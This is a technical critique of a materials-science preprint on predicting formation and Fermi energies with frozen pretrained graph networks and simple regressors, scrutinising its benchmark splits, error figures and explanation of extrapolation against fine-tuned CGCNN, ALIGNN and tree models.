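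The 139 compositions belong to only seven host types, so an "unseen host" will usually have the same arrangement of atoms as many training hosts, with one or two elements changed. Graphite is an exception, because holding back its composition removes the whole type. Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe the test as a step to "novel lattice geometries", which fits graphite much better than another metal selenide. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in most of their tests on left-out groups. Grouping by host type rather than composition would have been a much harsher test.

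The extreme-energy split isn't a clean test either, because it may include unseen hosts as well as extreme values. Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe its test compounds as belonging to families that also appear in the training data, but the threshold alone doesn't guarantee this. If a host itself has a very negative formation energy, all the compounds made from it could fall below −1.7 eV/atom, leaving none in the training data.

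### Results for formation energy

The table compares the Tokyo method (three frozen networks with SVR) with the CGCNN fine-tuned end-to-end. RMSE is in eV/atom.

| Split | RMSE, Tokyo method | RMSE, CGCNN | Reduction | R², Tokyo method | R², CGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055 | 0.063 | 13% | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Unseen hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 | 18% | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Extreme energies | 0.205 | 0.378 | 46% | 0.975 | 0.914 |
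| Combined | 0.199 | 0.308 | 35% | 0.966 | 0.918 |

Both models are very accurate on the random split, so freezing the networks does not reduce accuracy on ordinary predictions. With unseen hosts, the error grows by a factor of 1.8 for the Tokyo method and 1.9 for CGCNN. Because these increases are similar, most of the method's 18% advantage was already present on the random split.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi take the result for unseen hosts as a sign that pretrained features carry over better when they stay frozen. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Combining three networks and averaging four fits could plausibly beat a single network by 18% even if freezing made no difference. The figure also comes from one draw of roughly 28 host compositions out of 139, and the researchers give no range from repeated draws. The draw included graphite and an yttrium oxide host, which produced the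 most conspicuous errors, so another draw might well have given the method a lower RMSE.

In absolute terms, 0.099 eV/atom is a good result, about the size of the usual disagreement between DFT and experiment. It would still be too large for designing a battery. An electrode's average voltage follows directly from the intercalation energy, which is a difference between the energies of the filled and empty host. LiCoO₂ has four atoms for each lithium atom, so an error of 0.099 eV/atom in its formation energy would shift the calculated voltage by about 0.4 volts, in a cell of roughly 4 volts. LiC₆ has seven atoms per lithium, and the shift would be about 0.7 volts, several times graphite's actual voltage against lithium metal. (If the same model also predicted the energy of the empty host, some of the error might cancel.)

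### Is "collapse" the right word?

The method's clearest advantage is in predicting extreme energies. CGCNN's RMSE is six times as high there as on the random split, while the Tokyo method's is just under four times as high. Sugiura and Mizoguchi report that the Tokyo method's predictions extend well beyond the training range, while CGCNN's cluster near the edges of that range. They treat this clustering as an example of the collapse they attribute to end-to-end networks in general.

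CGCNN's R² of 0.914 is compatible with a collapse, because R² is a generous measure on this split. The test compounds form two clusters, one very stable and one unstable, with a gap of 1.8 eV/atom between them, so a model can get a high R² just by putting each compound on the correct side of the gap. Consider four invented compounds with true formation energies of −2.6, −2.0, 0.2 and 0.6 eV/atom, and a model that can only predict values within the training range of −1.7 to 0.1. Its best predictions are −1.7 for the first two compounds and 0.1 for the others. These give a poor RMSE of 0.54 eV/atom but an R² of 0.85.

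So the 0.914 shows that CGCNN still separates very stable compounds from unstable ones, but not that it extrapolates well. Its RMSE of 0.378 eV/atom is about a fifth of the width of the training range. "Collapse" is too strong a word for that, though it fits better for CGCNN's performance on the later alloys, where its R² fell below zero.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi pool the two ends of the range and don't report the number of test compounds or the size of the errors at each end. A model can be accurate at one end but not the other, and a chemist looking for exceptionally stable compounds cares only about the low end.

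### Which split is the hardest?

Both the method and CGCNN have a lower RMSE on the combined split than on the extreme-energy split. The method's drops slightly, from 0.205 to 0.199 eV/atom, and CGCNN's drops much more. Sugiura and Mizoguchi nevertheless call the combined split the most challenging of the four, since its test compounds have new hosts as well as extreme energies.

The looser thresholds are a likely reason. In the extreme-energy split, the training data cover a range of 1.8 eV/atom. In the combined split they can extend from −2.6 to 0.4 eV/atom, a range of 3.0, so a compound at −2.0 eV/atom counts as extreme only in the extreme-energy split. The grouping rule also dilutes the test set, because a single compound at 0.45 eV/atom brings in its whole group, including perhaps 47 compounds with unremarkable energies.

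The published figures allow a rough check. Dividing the RMSE by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ gives the standard deviation of the true values in the test set:

$$\frac{0.205}{\sqrt{1 - 0.975}} \approx 1.30 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.199}{\sqrt{1 - 0.966}} \approx 1.08$$

The test values are less spread out in the combined split (the CGCNN figures give almost the same two results). The method's error is about 16% of this spread on the extreme-energy split and 18% on the combined one, so the combined split is slightly harder. The mean absolute error is also slightly higher on the combined split, at 0.155 eV/atom compared with 0.150. These differences are small, and because the thresholds changed along with the hosts, the comparison can't show how much harder extreme energies are to predict when the host is also new. Running both splits with the same thresholds would have shown this.

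### Fermi energy

To see whether the method works for more than formation energy, Sugiura and Mizoguchi repeated the four tests with Fermi energy. In a metal at absolute zero, electrons fill the energy levels from the lowest up, and the Fermi energy is the energy of the highest filled level. It reflects how the electrons are distributed over the levels rather than how stable the crystal is. The errors below are in electronvolts rather than electronvolts per atom, so they aren't directly comparable with the formation energy errors above.

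| Split | RMSE, Tokyo method (eV) | RMSE, CGCNN (eV) | Reduction | R², Tokyo method | R², CGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.352 | 0.381 | 8% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Unseen hosts | 0.502 | 0.613 | 18% | 0.967 | 0.950 |
| Extreme values | 1.269 | 1.517 | 16% | 0.923 | 0.890 |
| Combined | 1.200 | 1.330 | 10% | 0.885 | 0.859 |

The Tokyo method predicts Fermi energy more accurately than CGCNN on every split, but where the values are extreme, its advantage is much smaller than for formation energy. Its RMSE is 16% lower than CGCNN's on the extreme-value split, compared with 46% lower for formation energy, and 10% lower on the combined split, compared with 35%. The gain is the same for both properties only on the unseen-host split. Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe the method as "substantially outperforming" the end-to-end network on Fermi energy, which overstates the 10% reduction.

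The method does better on mean absolute error, which on the extreme-value split is 0.641 eV, 39% lower than CGCNN's 1.043 eV. The typical prediction therefore improved a good deal, while a minority of very large errors kept the RMSE high. The method's RMSE is about twice its mean absolute error, compared with 1.4 times for formation energy. Ridge regression had a slightly lower RMSE than SVR on this split, at 1.229 eV, so the choice of regressor doesn't explain the large errors. The two researchers don't identify which compounds had them.

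They also don't give the thresholds for extreme Fermi energies, so it's unclear how far beyond the training range the models had to extrapolate. If the thresholds were further from the training data, that could explain some of the difference between the two properties.

Fermi energy is a slightly awkward choice of second property. A calculation on an endlessly repeating crystal has no empty space outside the crystal to define zero energy, so the program sets the zero by convention. A physically meaningful comparison of two materials' Fermi energies requires a further calculation to put them on a common scale, and Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't mention doing one. This does little harm to the test of prediction if every compound follows the same convention, but it makes the predicted number less useful to a chemist than a formation energy.

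### Properties still untested

Both properties come from DFT calculations on the same layered compounds, so the Fermi energy results extend the method to a new quantity but not to new materials. Sugiura and Mizoguchi suggest trying band gaps, mechanical stiffness and quantities used to assess catalysts next. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to move from the filled levels to the empty ones, and it largely determines whether a material conducts electricity.

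Predicting band gaps would be an easy and revealing test. The database of Kawaguchi and colleagues already lists band gaps and intercalation energies for the layered compounds, so testing either property would require no new DFT calculations. A band gap can't be negative, and it is exactly zero for every metal. A regressor that continues a trend beyond the training data could therefore predict impossible values, a problem that doesn't arise with formation energy.

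Other properties can't be determined from a single crystal structure. How fast lithium moves through an electrode depends on many atomic arrangements over time. The strength of ordinary metal depends on the many small crystals in it and the boundaries between them, and some properties depend on defects such as missing atoms. Sugiura and Mizoguchi expect that the method may need to be extended for these properties. This is a serious restriction for batteries, since an electrode material with an excellent formation energy is of little use if lithium can barely move through it.

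## How well does it predict alloys added to the database later?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi also tested their method on alloys from the 2018 and 2021 releases of the Materials Project. The release dates determined which alloys were held back, whereas for the layered compounds Sugiura and Mizoguchi chose the materials themselves. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) devised the alloy test before the Tokyo method existed, to find out whether models trained on one release of a database still work on the materials in a later one. Their study, *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, was published in *npj Computational Materials* in 2023.

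### Models from 2018, alloys from 2021

Li and colleagues defined an alloy as any material made only of the first 34 metals in the periodic table, from lithium to barium. This definition includes iron, nickel, aluminium and silver but excludes gold, platinum, tungsten and lead. The 2021 release contains 7,800 such alloys. Of these, 2,261 were already in the 2018 release, and the other 5,539 form the test set.

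Li and colleagues drew their training data from the whole 2018 release of 69,239 materials, not just the alloys. Their main model was ALIGNN, a graph network that includes bond angles and at the time led a public ranking for predicting formation energies. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.022 eV/atom on a random share of the 2018 data and 0.297 eV/atom on the later alloys, more than 13 times as high.

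Most of that increase came from alloys with true formation energies above 0.5 eV/atom. ALIGNN's predictions were still reasonable below that level, but above it, the network underestimated a large share of the energies by 0.5 to 3.5 eV/atom. The error was often nearly as large as the formation energy because the network predicted values near zero, as it would for ordinary alloys. Some predictions were even negative, which would make a very unstable alloy look like a promising candidate.

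Li and colleagues also tried three models that use 90 features calculated by fixed formulas. A random forest averages many separately built decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. A linear forest fits a ridge regression, then fits a random forest to the regression's errors. These models took about 0.02 processor-hours to train, whereas ALIGNN took 28 hours on graphics processors and another 224 on ordinary ones. Their MAEs were three to five times ALIGNN's on the random split, but on the later alloys XGBoost did better than ALIGNN on every measure, with an RMSE of 0.537 eV/atom against 0.747.

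### Distorted crystals with few neighbours

A shortage of particular elements in the training data doesn't explain the failures. Few of the 2018 alloys contain potassium, rubidium or caesium, yet ALIGNN's errors for later alloys of these metals were small. Across all 34 metals, the number of training alloys containing a metal had almost no correlation with the error on test alloys containing it.

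Unfamiliar symmetry alone doesn't explain the bad predictions either. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry. Group 38 has only 4 alloys in the training set and 1,045 in the test set, and ALIGNN predicted these reasonably well, although their energies extend far beyond those of the four training alloys. Group 187 has 15 training alloys and 538 test alloys, and the predictions were good there too. The bad predictions were mostly for three-metal alloys in group 71.

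The badly predicted alloys differ from the others in their geometry. Their atoms have few nearest neighbours, and the distances to those neighbours vary a lot. On the feature that measures this variation, the 2018 alloys cover only the lowest third of the full range. Li and colleagues also mapped the alloys with UMAP, which flattens many-dimensional data onto a plane while trying to keep similar items close together. Most of the badly predicted alloys form a separate cluster on the map.

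The Tokyo results come from a benchmark that tests structural extrapolation at least as much as property extrapolation. The 2018 release as a whole includes formation energies up to 4.389 eV/atom, and the highest in the test set is 4.416. ALIGNN therefore faced hardly any test alloys with energies beyond the range of the 2018 release, but it still failed. Examples of high energies among other kinds of materials weren't enough when the alloys' structures were so unusual. The benchmark also differs from most of the tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, a later study also led by Kangming Li, where supposedly new materials turned out to lie among familiar ones.

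The database changed how it corrects DFT energies between 2018 and 2021, but this should not have affected the alloys. Materials Project's *Database Versions*, a log of releases, lists a new correction scheme in May 2021 that altered the formation energies of many compounds. The corrections apply to compounds of non-metals and metalloids such as oxygen, chlorine, silicon and tellurium, and none of these elements is among the 34 metals.

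### Fifty extra calculations

Li and colleagues proposed several ways to spot unreliable predictions. The UMAP map needs only the structures, so a researcher can draw it before computing any new energies and be wary of predictions for alloys in isolated islands. Disagreement between models is another warning sign. The test alloys formed two clusters when sorted by how much the models disagreed. ALIGNN and XGBoost differed by an average of 0.69 eV/atom in one cluster and 0.07 eV/atom in the other. The spread of predictions among a random forest's own trees worked less well, since it flagged many alloys that the model predicted accurately and missed some that it predicted poorly.

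The next step is to compute a few of the suspicious alloys and retrain. Li and colleagues used the random forest for this because it is quick to update. Adding 50 alloys picked at random from the island reduced its MAE on the test alloys from 0.382 to 0.13 eV/atom. Adding 50 picked at random from the whole test set reduced it only to 0.27 eV/atom, and reaching 0.13 took about five times as many. Choosing the alloys on which three models disagreed most worked slightly better than picking at random from the island.

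With no added alloys, the Tokyo method has an MAE of 0.143 eV/atom on the same test. The weakest of Li and colleagues' four models does about as well by this measure when given 50 well-chosen DFT results. For a group that can run DFT, 50 calculations are a modest amount of work, and the group could also use them with the Tokyo method. The comparison is little help in judging the largest errors, though, because Li and colleagues tracked only the MAE in this experiment.

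If no new calculations are possible, they recommend models with a linear part, which can continue a trend beyond the training data. The linear forest had a much lower RMSE than the plain random forest (0.606 eV/atom against 0.879). But the advantage of both the linear forest and XGBoost depended on training on the tens of thousands of other materials in the 2018 release. When trained on the 2,261 alloys alone, both models did about as badly as the random forest.

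### The Tokyo results

Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained only on those 2,261 alloys. The table shows their results on the later alloys beside those of Li and colleagues. Errors are in eV/atom.

| Model | Formation energies used for training | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo method | 2018 alloys | 0.143 | 0.296 | 0.873 |
| XGBoost | 2018 release, all materials | 0.239 | 0.537 | 0.582 |
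| Linear forest | 2018 release, all materials | 0.327 | 0.606 | 0.469 |
| ALIGNN | 2018 release, all materials | 0.297 | 0.747 | 0.194 |
| CGCNN, fine-tuned end-to-end | 2018 alloys | 0.356 | 0.876 | −0.112 |
| Random forest | 2018 release, all materials | 0.382 | 0.879 | −0.119 |

The Tokyo method's RMSE is 45% lower than that of XGBoost, the best earlier model, and its MAE is 40% lower. All six models in the table were tested on the same alloys but not all trained on the same data, although Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe the earlier methods as evaluated on identical data. Dividing each model's RMSE by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ gives the spread of the test values, which is about 0.83 eV/atom in every row, as expected if the test alloys were the same.

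The difference in training data could favour either method. XGBoost had about 30 times as many formation energies, while the Tokyo method had features from networks pretrained on the OC20 catalysis data. If XGBoost trained on the alloys alone has an RMSE close to the random forest's 0.88, as Li and colleagues' remark suggests, the Tokyo method's gain with equal numbers of formation energies would be about two thirds rather than 45%. That would be an impressive result for a researcher with only a couple of thousand examples, and arguably a more useful one than the headline figure.

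### About 480 alloys

The headline figure comes from dividing the test alloys at 1.575 eV/atom, the highest formation energy among the 2018 alloys.

| Formation energy of the test alloys | RMSE, Tokyo method | RMSE, CGCNN | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 0.151 | 0.332 | 55% |
| Above 1.575 eV/atom | 0.881 | 2.778 | 68% |
| All | 0.296 | 0.876 | 66% |

The preprint doesn't give the number of alloys above the line, but these errors are enough to work it out. The square of the overall RMSE is a weighted average of the squares for the two groups. If $p$ is the share of alloys above 1.575 eV/atom, the Tokyo method's figures give:

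$$0.296^2 = (1-p)\times 0.151^2 + p\times 0.881^2$$

$$p = \frac{0.296^2 - 0.151^2}{0.881^2 - 0.151^2} = \frac{0.0648}{0.7534} \approx 0.086$$

The same calculation with CGCNN's figures is a useful check, because the share can't depend on the model:

$$p = \frac{0.876^2 - 0.332^2}{2.778^2 - 0.332^2} = \frac{0.6572}{7.6071} \approx 0.086$$

About 8.6% of the test alloys, or roughly 480 of the 5,539, lie above the training range. They account for about 76% of the Tokyo method's total squared error and 87% of CGCNN's, calculated as their share of the test alloys times their mean squared error, divided by the overall mean squared error. These alloys are therefore the main reason CGCNN's R² is negative.

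These 480 alloys are probably not very diverse. ALIGNN made its worst errors mostly on distorted alloys in space group 71, which suggests that many of the most unstable alloys belong to that one family. If so, the 68% measures how two models handle one unusual kind of crystal, and a different set of later alloys could have produced a rather different figure.

CGCNN's error of 2.778 eV/atom also says something about how the network failed. Suppose a model gave every alloy above the range the value 1.575, the highest it had trained on. Its largest possible miss would be 2.841 eV/atom, for the single most unstable alloy at 4.416, and most of its misses would presumably be much smaller. CGCNN's typical error is almost as large as that maximum. It must have placed many of these alloys well below the top of its training range, much as ALIGNN did. An inability to predict values above the range would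 not by itself produce such large errors. (Sugiura and Mizoguchi report that CGCNN's outputs reached about 2 eV/atom, so it could exceed the range somewhat.)

CGCNN also did poorly within the training range, with an error of 0.332 eV/atom, although Sugiura and Mizoguchi call that reasonable. The formation energies of the 2018 alloys have a standard deviation of only 0.313 eV/atom, so a model that always predicted their average would have an error of 0.313 eV/atom on those alloys. The formation energies of the later alloys within the range may vary more than that, which would make CGCNN's result look better. Still, its error is more than five times the 0.063 eV/atom that the same kind of network achieved on a random split of the layered compounds.

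The preprint labels this group "interpolation", which is only partly right. Most of the 2018 alloys have formation energies between −1 and 1 eV/atom, so there are very few examples near a test alloy at 1.4 eV/atom. ALIGNN's large errors began at 0.5 eV/atom, so this group must include some of the strange structures. The Tokyo method's 55% reduction in error here, which applies to more than 90% of the test alloys, may therefore reflect better structural extrapolation.

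### What the 68% does not cover

The formation energies of the 2018 training alloys range from −1.090 to 1.575 eV/atom, and those of the test alloys from −0.953 to 4.416 eV/atom. No test alloy is more stable, relative to its elements, than the most stable training alloy. The test therefore covers extrapolation only towards higher formation energies, where the alloys are too unstable to be worth making.

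These alloys are extremely unstable. Heat can stabilise a mixture that has a positive formation energy, because mixing increases disorder, but for three metals in equal parts at 1,000 kelvin this effect offsets at most about 0.1 eV/atom. These alloys have formation energies above 1.575 eV/atom, far more than this effect can offset. More accurate predictions are still useful for rejecting them, because some would have passed a screen based on ALIGNN's predictions.

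Sugiura and Mizoguchi write that the 68% improvement translates directly into fewer false negatives in screening. In a search for stable materials, a false negative is a good candidate that the model rejects. But the older networks' errors in this test were mostly false positives, where bad candidates looked good, so the benefit shown here is fewer false positives. That doesn't show whether the method would recognise an alloy more stable than any in its training data. The layered compounds offer only indirect evidence on this, because the published errors for them combine both ends of the range.

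The RMSE of 0.881 eV/atom is also large for the energy range it covers. If the roughly 480 alloys were spread evenly between 1.575 and 4.416 eV/atom, their standard deviation would be 0.82, so predicting their average energy every time would do slightly better than the Tokyo method. The method had no access to that average, so the comparison is unfair, but it means the RMSE alone can't show that the method puts these alloys in the right order. Sugiura and Mizoguchi report that it captures their relative stability, but they give no rank correlation, which would measure this directly, and they give R² only for the whole test set. The order hardly matters for rejecting bad candidates, since an alloy at 3 eV/atom would be rejected even if the prediction were 2.

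### A weak opponent

The choice of rival also flatters the 68%. The fine-tuned CGCNN has the second-worst RMSE in the table, ahead of only the random forest, and by a hair. Li and colleagues don't give separate errors above 1.575 eV/atom for their models, but the share of 8.6% sets an upper limit. In the extreme case where all of XGBoost's squared error came from alloys above the line, its RMSE there would be:

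$$\sqrt{\frac{0.537^2}{0.086}} \approx 1.83\ \text{eV/atom}$$

Any error on the other alloys would make the true figure lower, so the Tokyo method reduces error above the training range by at most 52% compared with XGBoost and at most about 65% compared with ALIGNN.

The preprint says that tree-based methods such as XGBoost "fundamentally failed" to extrapolate beyond moderate formation energies. Li and colleagues were less critical, concluding that XGBoost predicted the high-energy alloys considerably better than ALIGNN did. But their XGBoost model had trained on energies up to 4.389 eV/atom, so it had to extrapolate very little in energy during the test.

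The comparison includes no universal interatomic potentials, which are newer, large pretrained models that might have performed better. Riebesell et al. (2025) found them more accurate than every other type of model they tested for materials discovery. However, *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) reports that these models are also less accurate for unstable alloys, with every model's error rising with formation energy.

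Sugiura and Mizoguchi fine-tuned CGCNN only once, on about 1,700 alloys, three quarters of the 2,261. With so few examples, chance can also considerably affect the result, for example through which alloys fall into the validation set or the order in which the others are used for training. Different runs can agree closely on familiar materials but diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the training data do little to constrain the predictions.

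Sugiura and Mizoguchi fixed all the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so they can repeat a run exactly. The preprint doesn't report how much the result would vary with other seeds. A threefold gap would probably remain, but it's harder to tell from a single run whether the reduction is really 68%, or closer to 55% or 75%.

### Had the pretrained networks already trained on these alloys?

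If Sugiura and Mizoguchi were wrong that OC20 contains none of these alloys, the method might owe part of its success to familiarity.

The claim is doubtful for some of the alloys because Chanussot and colleagues built OC20's slabs from materials in the same database as the benchmark. They accepted materials of one, two or three elements, and about 81% of the calculations involve surfaces that contain transition metals. A stable alloy of two common metals, such as nickel aluminide, is the kind of material that qualifies. OC20 has no entries for bulk crystals, as the preprint correctly states, but many of the atoms in a slab are arranged much as they are in the bulk.

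The dates don't rule out an overlap with the test alloys either. The OC20 paper appeared in October 2020, and Materials Project (2020) had announced several thousand new materials that June. According to the project's log, the March, May and November releases of 2021 added no new materials, so many of the "2021" alloys were probably in the database while OC20 was still in preparation.

Chanussot and colleagues excluded from OC20 any material with a positive formation energy or an energy more than 0.1 eV/atom above the most stable combination of competing compounds, so none of the roughly 480 alloys behind the headline 68% can have supplied a surface to that dataset. The comparison CGCNN also started from OC20 weights, so any benefit from familiar alloys would have helped both methods.

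Any overlap would matter more for the error of 0.151 eV/atom within the training range, and for the comparison with XGBoost and ALIGNN, which had no OC20 pretraining. Even there the effect is probably small, because pretraining could have exposed the model to an alloy's structure but not to its formation energy. OC20 also includes only 5,243 of the 27,775 possible combinations of up to three of its 55 elements. It has no lithium, beryllium, magnesium or barium, which excludes every alloy containing any of these metals.

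Comparing Materials Project identifiers would show which of the 7,800 alloys the two datasets share, and the test errors could then be recalculated without them. *OC20_S2EF_val_id Dataset*, by Chanussot, Das and colleagues, lists the identifier of the source crystal for each structure. One record in *OC20 IS2RES val id*, for example, lists mp-1642, a tantalum nitride, as the source of its slab.

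## Why would separating the two steps help?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi attribute their gains to the separation itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. End-to-end training adjusts the features and the final prediction together, using target values from a limited range. This distorts what the network learned about structure during pretraining and ties its output to that range.
2. Frozen features can't change in this way, so they keep what the network learned.
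3. A simple regressor predicts with a weighted sum, which can continue a trend past the highest and lowest values in the training data.

If this explanation is right, chemists looking for extreme materials should avoid end-to-end training, however good the network is. But if the gain comes mainly from using three networks, or from the kinds of structure in OC20, a better network with more careful fine-tuning might do just as well.

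### Is a network confined to its training range?

Nothing in CGCNN's design keeps its output within the range of its training data. Its last layer is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, as in ridge regression, and has no upper limit. A random forest's predictions do stay within the training range, because each one is an average of training values. On the alloys, CGCNN's highest predictions reached about 2 eV/atom, about 0.4 eV/atom above anything in its training data, although a caption in the supplement describes it as unable to predict beyond the training range.

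A ceiling at 1.575 eV/atom, the top of the training range, wouldn't explain the size of CGCNN's errors either. If the roughly 480 alloys above it were spread evenly up to 4.416 eV/atom, a model that answered 1.575 for all of them would have an RMSE of 1.64 eV/atom (the width of that interval divided by $\sqrt{3}$), well below CGCNN's 2.778. With the same even spread, a model giving one answer for all of these alloys would have to answer about 0.34 eV/atom to do that badly:

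$$\sqrt{(2.996 - 0.34)^2 + 0.82^2} \approx 2.78$$

Here 2.996 is the average of the evenly spread energies and 0.82 is their standard deviation. The real alloys' energies are surely not spread so evenly, and CGCNN didn't predict the same value for all of them, but the figure suggests how far inside the training range many of its predictions were.

Unfamiliar structures may better explain ALIGNN's similar failure. A narrow range of target values can't explain it, since the model's training data included energies almost as high as any in the test.

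*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar pattern in other kinds of data, where a network's predictions often converge towards a constant as its inputs move away from the training data. That constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for a network trained on squared errors is the average of the training values. CGCNN's errors on the alloys fit this fairly well, although its predictions near 2 eV/atom show that it hadn't fully converged to a constant.

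For the layered compounds, by contrast, CGCNN's predictions for extreme energies cluster near the edges of the training range. This may be partly due to how the researchers built the test. Suppose a model's features can't distinguish two compounds with energies of −1.9 and −1.5 eV/atom. The best prediction for both would be −1.7, but the extreme-energy split removes the compound at −1.9 from the training data, so the model predicts −1.5 for both and misses the removed one by 0.4. Any model has this bias towards the middle, including SVR and ridge regression, but it shrinks as the features distinguish compounds better. A model with richer features would therefore do better on this split even if end-to-end training did no harm.

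*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also gives direct evidence that neural networks can go beyond their training range. It studies networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line from the origin, the network's predictions quickly start to follow a straight line too. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always had an R² above 0.99. Such a network can therefore predict values far higher than any it trained on.

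Whether those values are correct depends on the target and the training data. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear targets well if the training inputs extended in every direction from the origin, but often made errors if one input was constant in training or some inputs were always positive. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks, but networks of other widths and depths behaved the same way in experiments.

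CGCNN is more complicated than these networks, so the result applies most directly to its last layers, which turn the feature vector into a number. The result may also explain why the alloys were hard to predict. The 2018 alloys include none with the most distorted geometry, so they lack examples in the direction that matters most.

Xu and colleagues also give a reason to prefer a simple regressor. Without noise, a linear model can recover a linear target as long as no input is a linear combination of the others in the training data. A neural network needs examples in every direction, because it can represent many more functions that fit the training data but differ elsewhere. For instance, two points at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ determine a straight line, including its value at $x = -1$, but a ReLU network that fits both points can still change slope at zero and give a different value at $x =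 -1$.

### Does fine-tuning damage good features?

This part of the argument has the strongest theoretical support. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes a pretrained network and trains only a new linear last layer, called the head. Ridge regression on frozen features is a form of linear probing.

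They analysed a simplified network with two linear layers:

$$\hat{y} = v \cdot (Bx)$$

$B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and $v$ is the head. Fine-tuning changes $B$ only in directions that the training inputs contain. In other directions the features stay the same, but the head has adapted to the changed features.

For example, suppose two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, describe each crystal, and pretraining has found the perfect feature, $h = x_1 + x_2$. The property to predict is $2h$. The training data contain only one crystal, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a property value of 2.

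Linear probing keeps the feature and learns a head of 2, which is correct for every crystal. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole formula:

$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Suppose $v$ starts at 0 and $b_1$ and $b_2$ start at 1. The only training crystal has $x_2 = 0$, so training never changes $b_2$. Training increases $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends with $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$.

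| Crystal | True value | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0$ (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 0,\ x_2 = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 1$ | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |

Both methods fit the training crystal perfectly, but fine-tuning underestimates the other two. Stopping the training early wouldn't help, because $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2, the value required for the second crystal. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this for cases where the pretrained features are perfect, the head starts at random, and the new data include directions missing from training. In these cases, fine-tuning has some error on the new data throughout training, whereas linear probing ends with none.

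The result depends on pretraining finding good features. If it had instead found $h = x_1 + 2x_2$, linear probing would predict 4 for the second crystal, while fine-tuning would predict 2.5, much closer to the true value of 2.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the idea on image classification, using ten test sets that differed from the training images (photographs instead of sketches, for example). The table shows average accuracy.

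| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training images closely. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing. In one dataset, fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference was modest.

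The Tokyo results on Fermi energy contain a similar trade-off, which Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't discuss. It appears when ridge regression takes the place of SVR (RMSE in eV):

| Split | Ridge | SVR | CGCNN | Ridge compared with CGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.436 | 0.352 | 0.381 | 14% higher |
| Unseen hosts | 0.575 | 0.502 | 0.613 | 6% lower |
| Extreme values | 1.229 | 1.269 | 1.517 | 19% lower |
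| Combined | 1.258 | 1.200 | 1.330 | 5% lower |

Ridge regression on frozen features is worse than fine-tuning for familiar compounds and better for unfamiliar ones, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But it used three networks, so this isn't a clean test of their prediction. The error reductions of 5% and 6% are also small for performance that Sugiura and Mizoguchi call "substantially superior". SVR has a lower error than CGCNN even on the random split, probably because it can fit curved relationships, which lets it adapt to the new property without changing the features.

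This theory supports freezing, but its mechanism differs from the one Sugiura and Mizoguchi propose. They blame "optimization pressure from limited target property ranges". Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to directions missing from the training inputs and to a head that starts far from the right answer, and the range of the target has no special role in their analysis.

A poor head is easy to fix. Kumar and colleagues first trained the head on frozen features, then fine-tuned the whole network. The features changed about 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was the highest of the three methods on both kinds of image. The final stage is still end-to-end training, so if the same recipe made CGCNN extrapolate well to the alloys, that would refute the claim that end-to-end training "fundamentally limits" extrapolation. Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't report trying it,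 or say whether their CGCNN's last layers started from random weights.

Newer work on materials also suggests that fine-tuning should be limited rather than avoided. *Exploring Transfer Learning for Materials Property Prediction* covers fine-tuning MACE-MP-0, a fairly small model pretrained on crystal structures and their DFT energies, to predict mechanical and electronic properties. Starting from the pretrained weights consistently beat starting from random ones. However, pretraining sometimes interfered with the new task, and regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, could improve the results. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better predictions for unfamiliar materials when a model keeps training on its original task alongside the new one.

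### How far can a simple regressor continue a trend?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi write that SVR and ridge regression "extrapolate inherently", but one of their own tests is hard to reconcile with this. They fitted SVR to features from Matminer, a software library that uses fixed formulas to calculate descriptions of a material, for example from the properties of its elements. On alloys above the training range, this model's RMSE was 2.262 eV/atom. That is 19% lower than CGCNN's 2.778, but much higher than the 0.881 that SVR reached with pretrained features. It is even higher than the 1.64 estimated earlier for a model that predicts the top value of the training range for every such alloy.

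Matminer features are fixed without using formation energies, so the limited range of the targets can't have distorted them. The model still fails badly, even though it is fully decoupled in the Tokyo method's sense.

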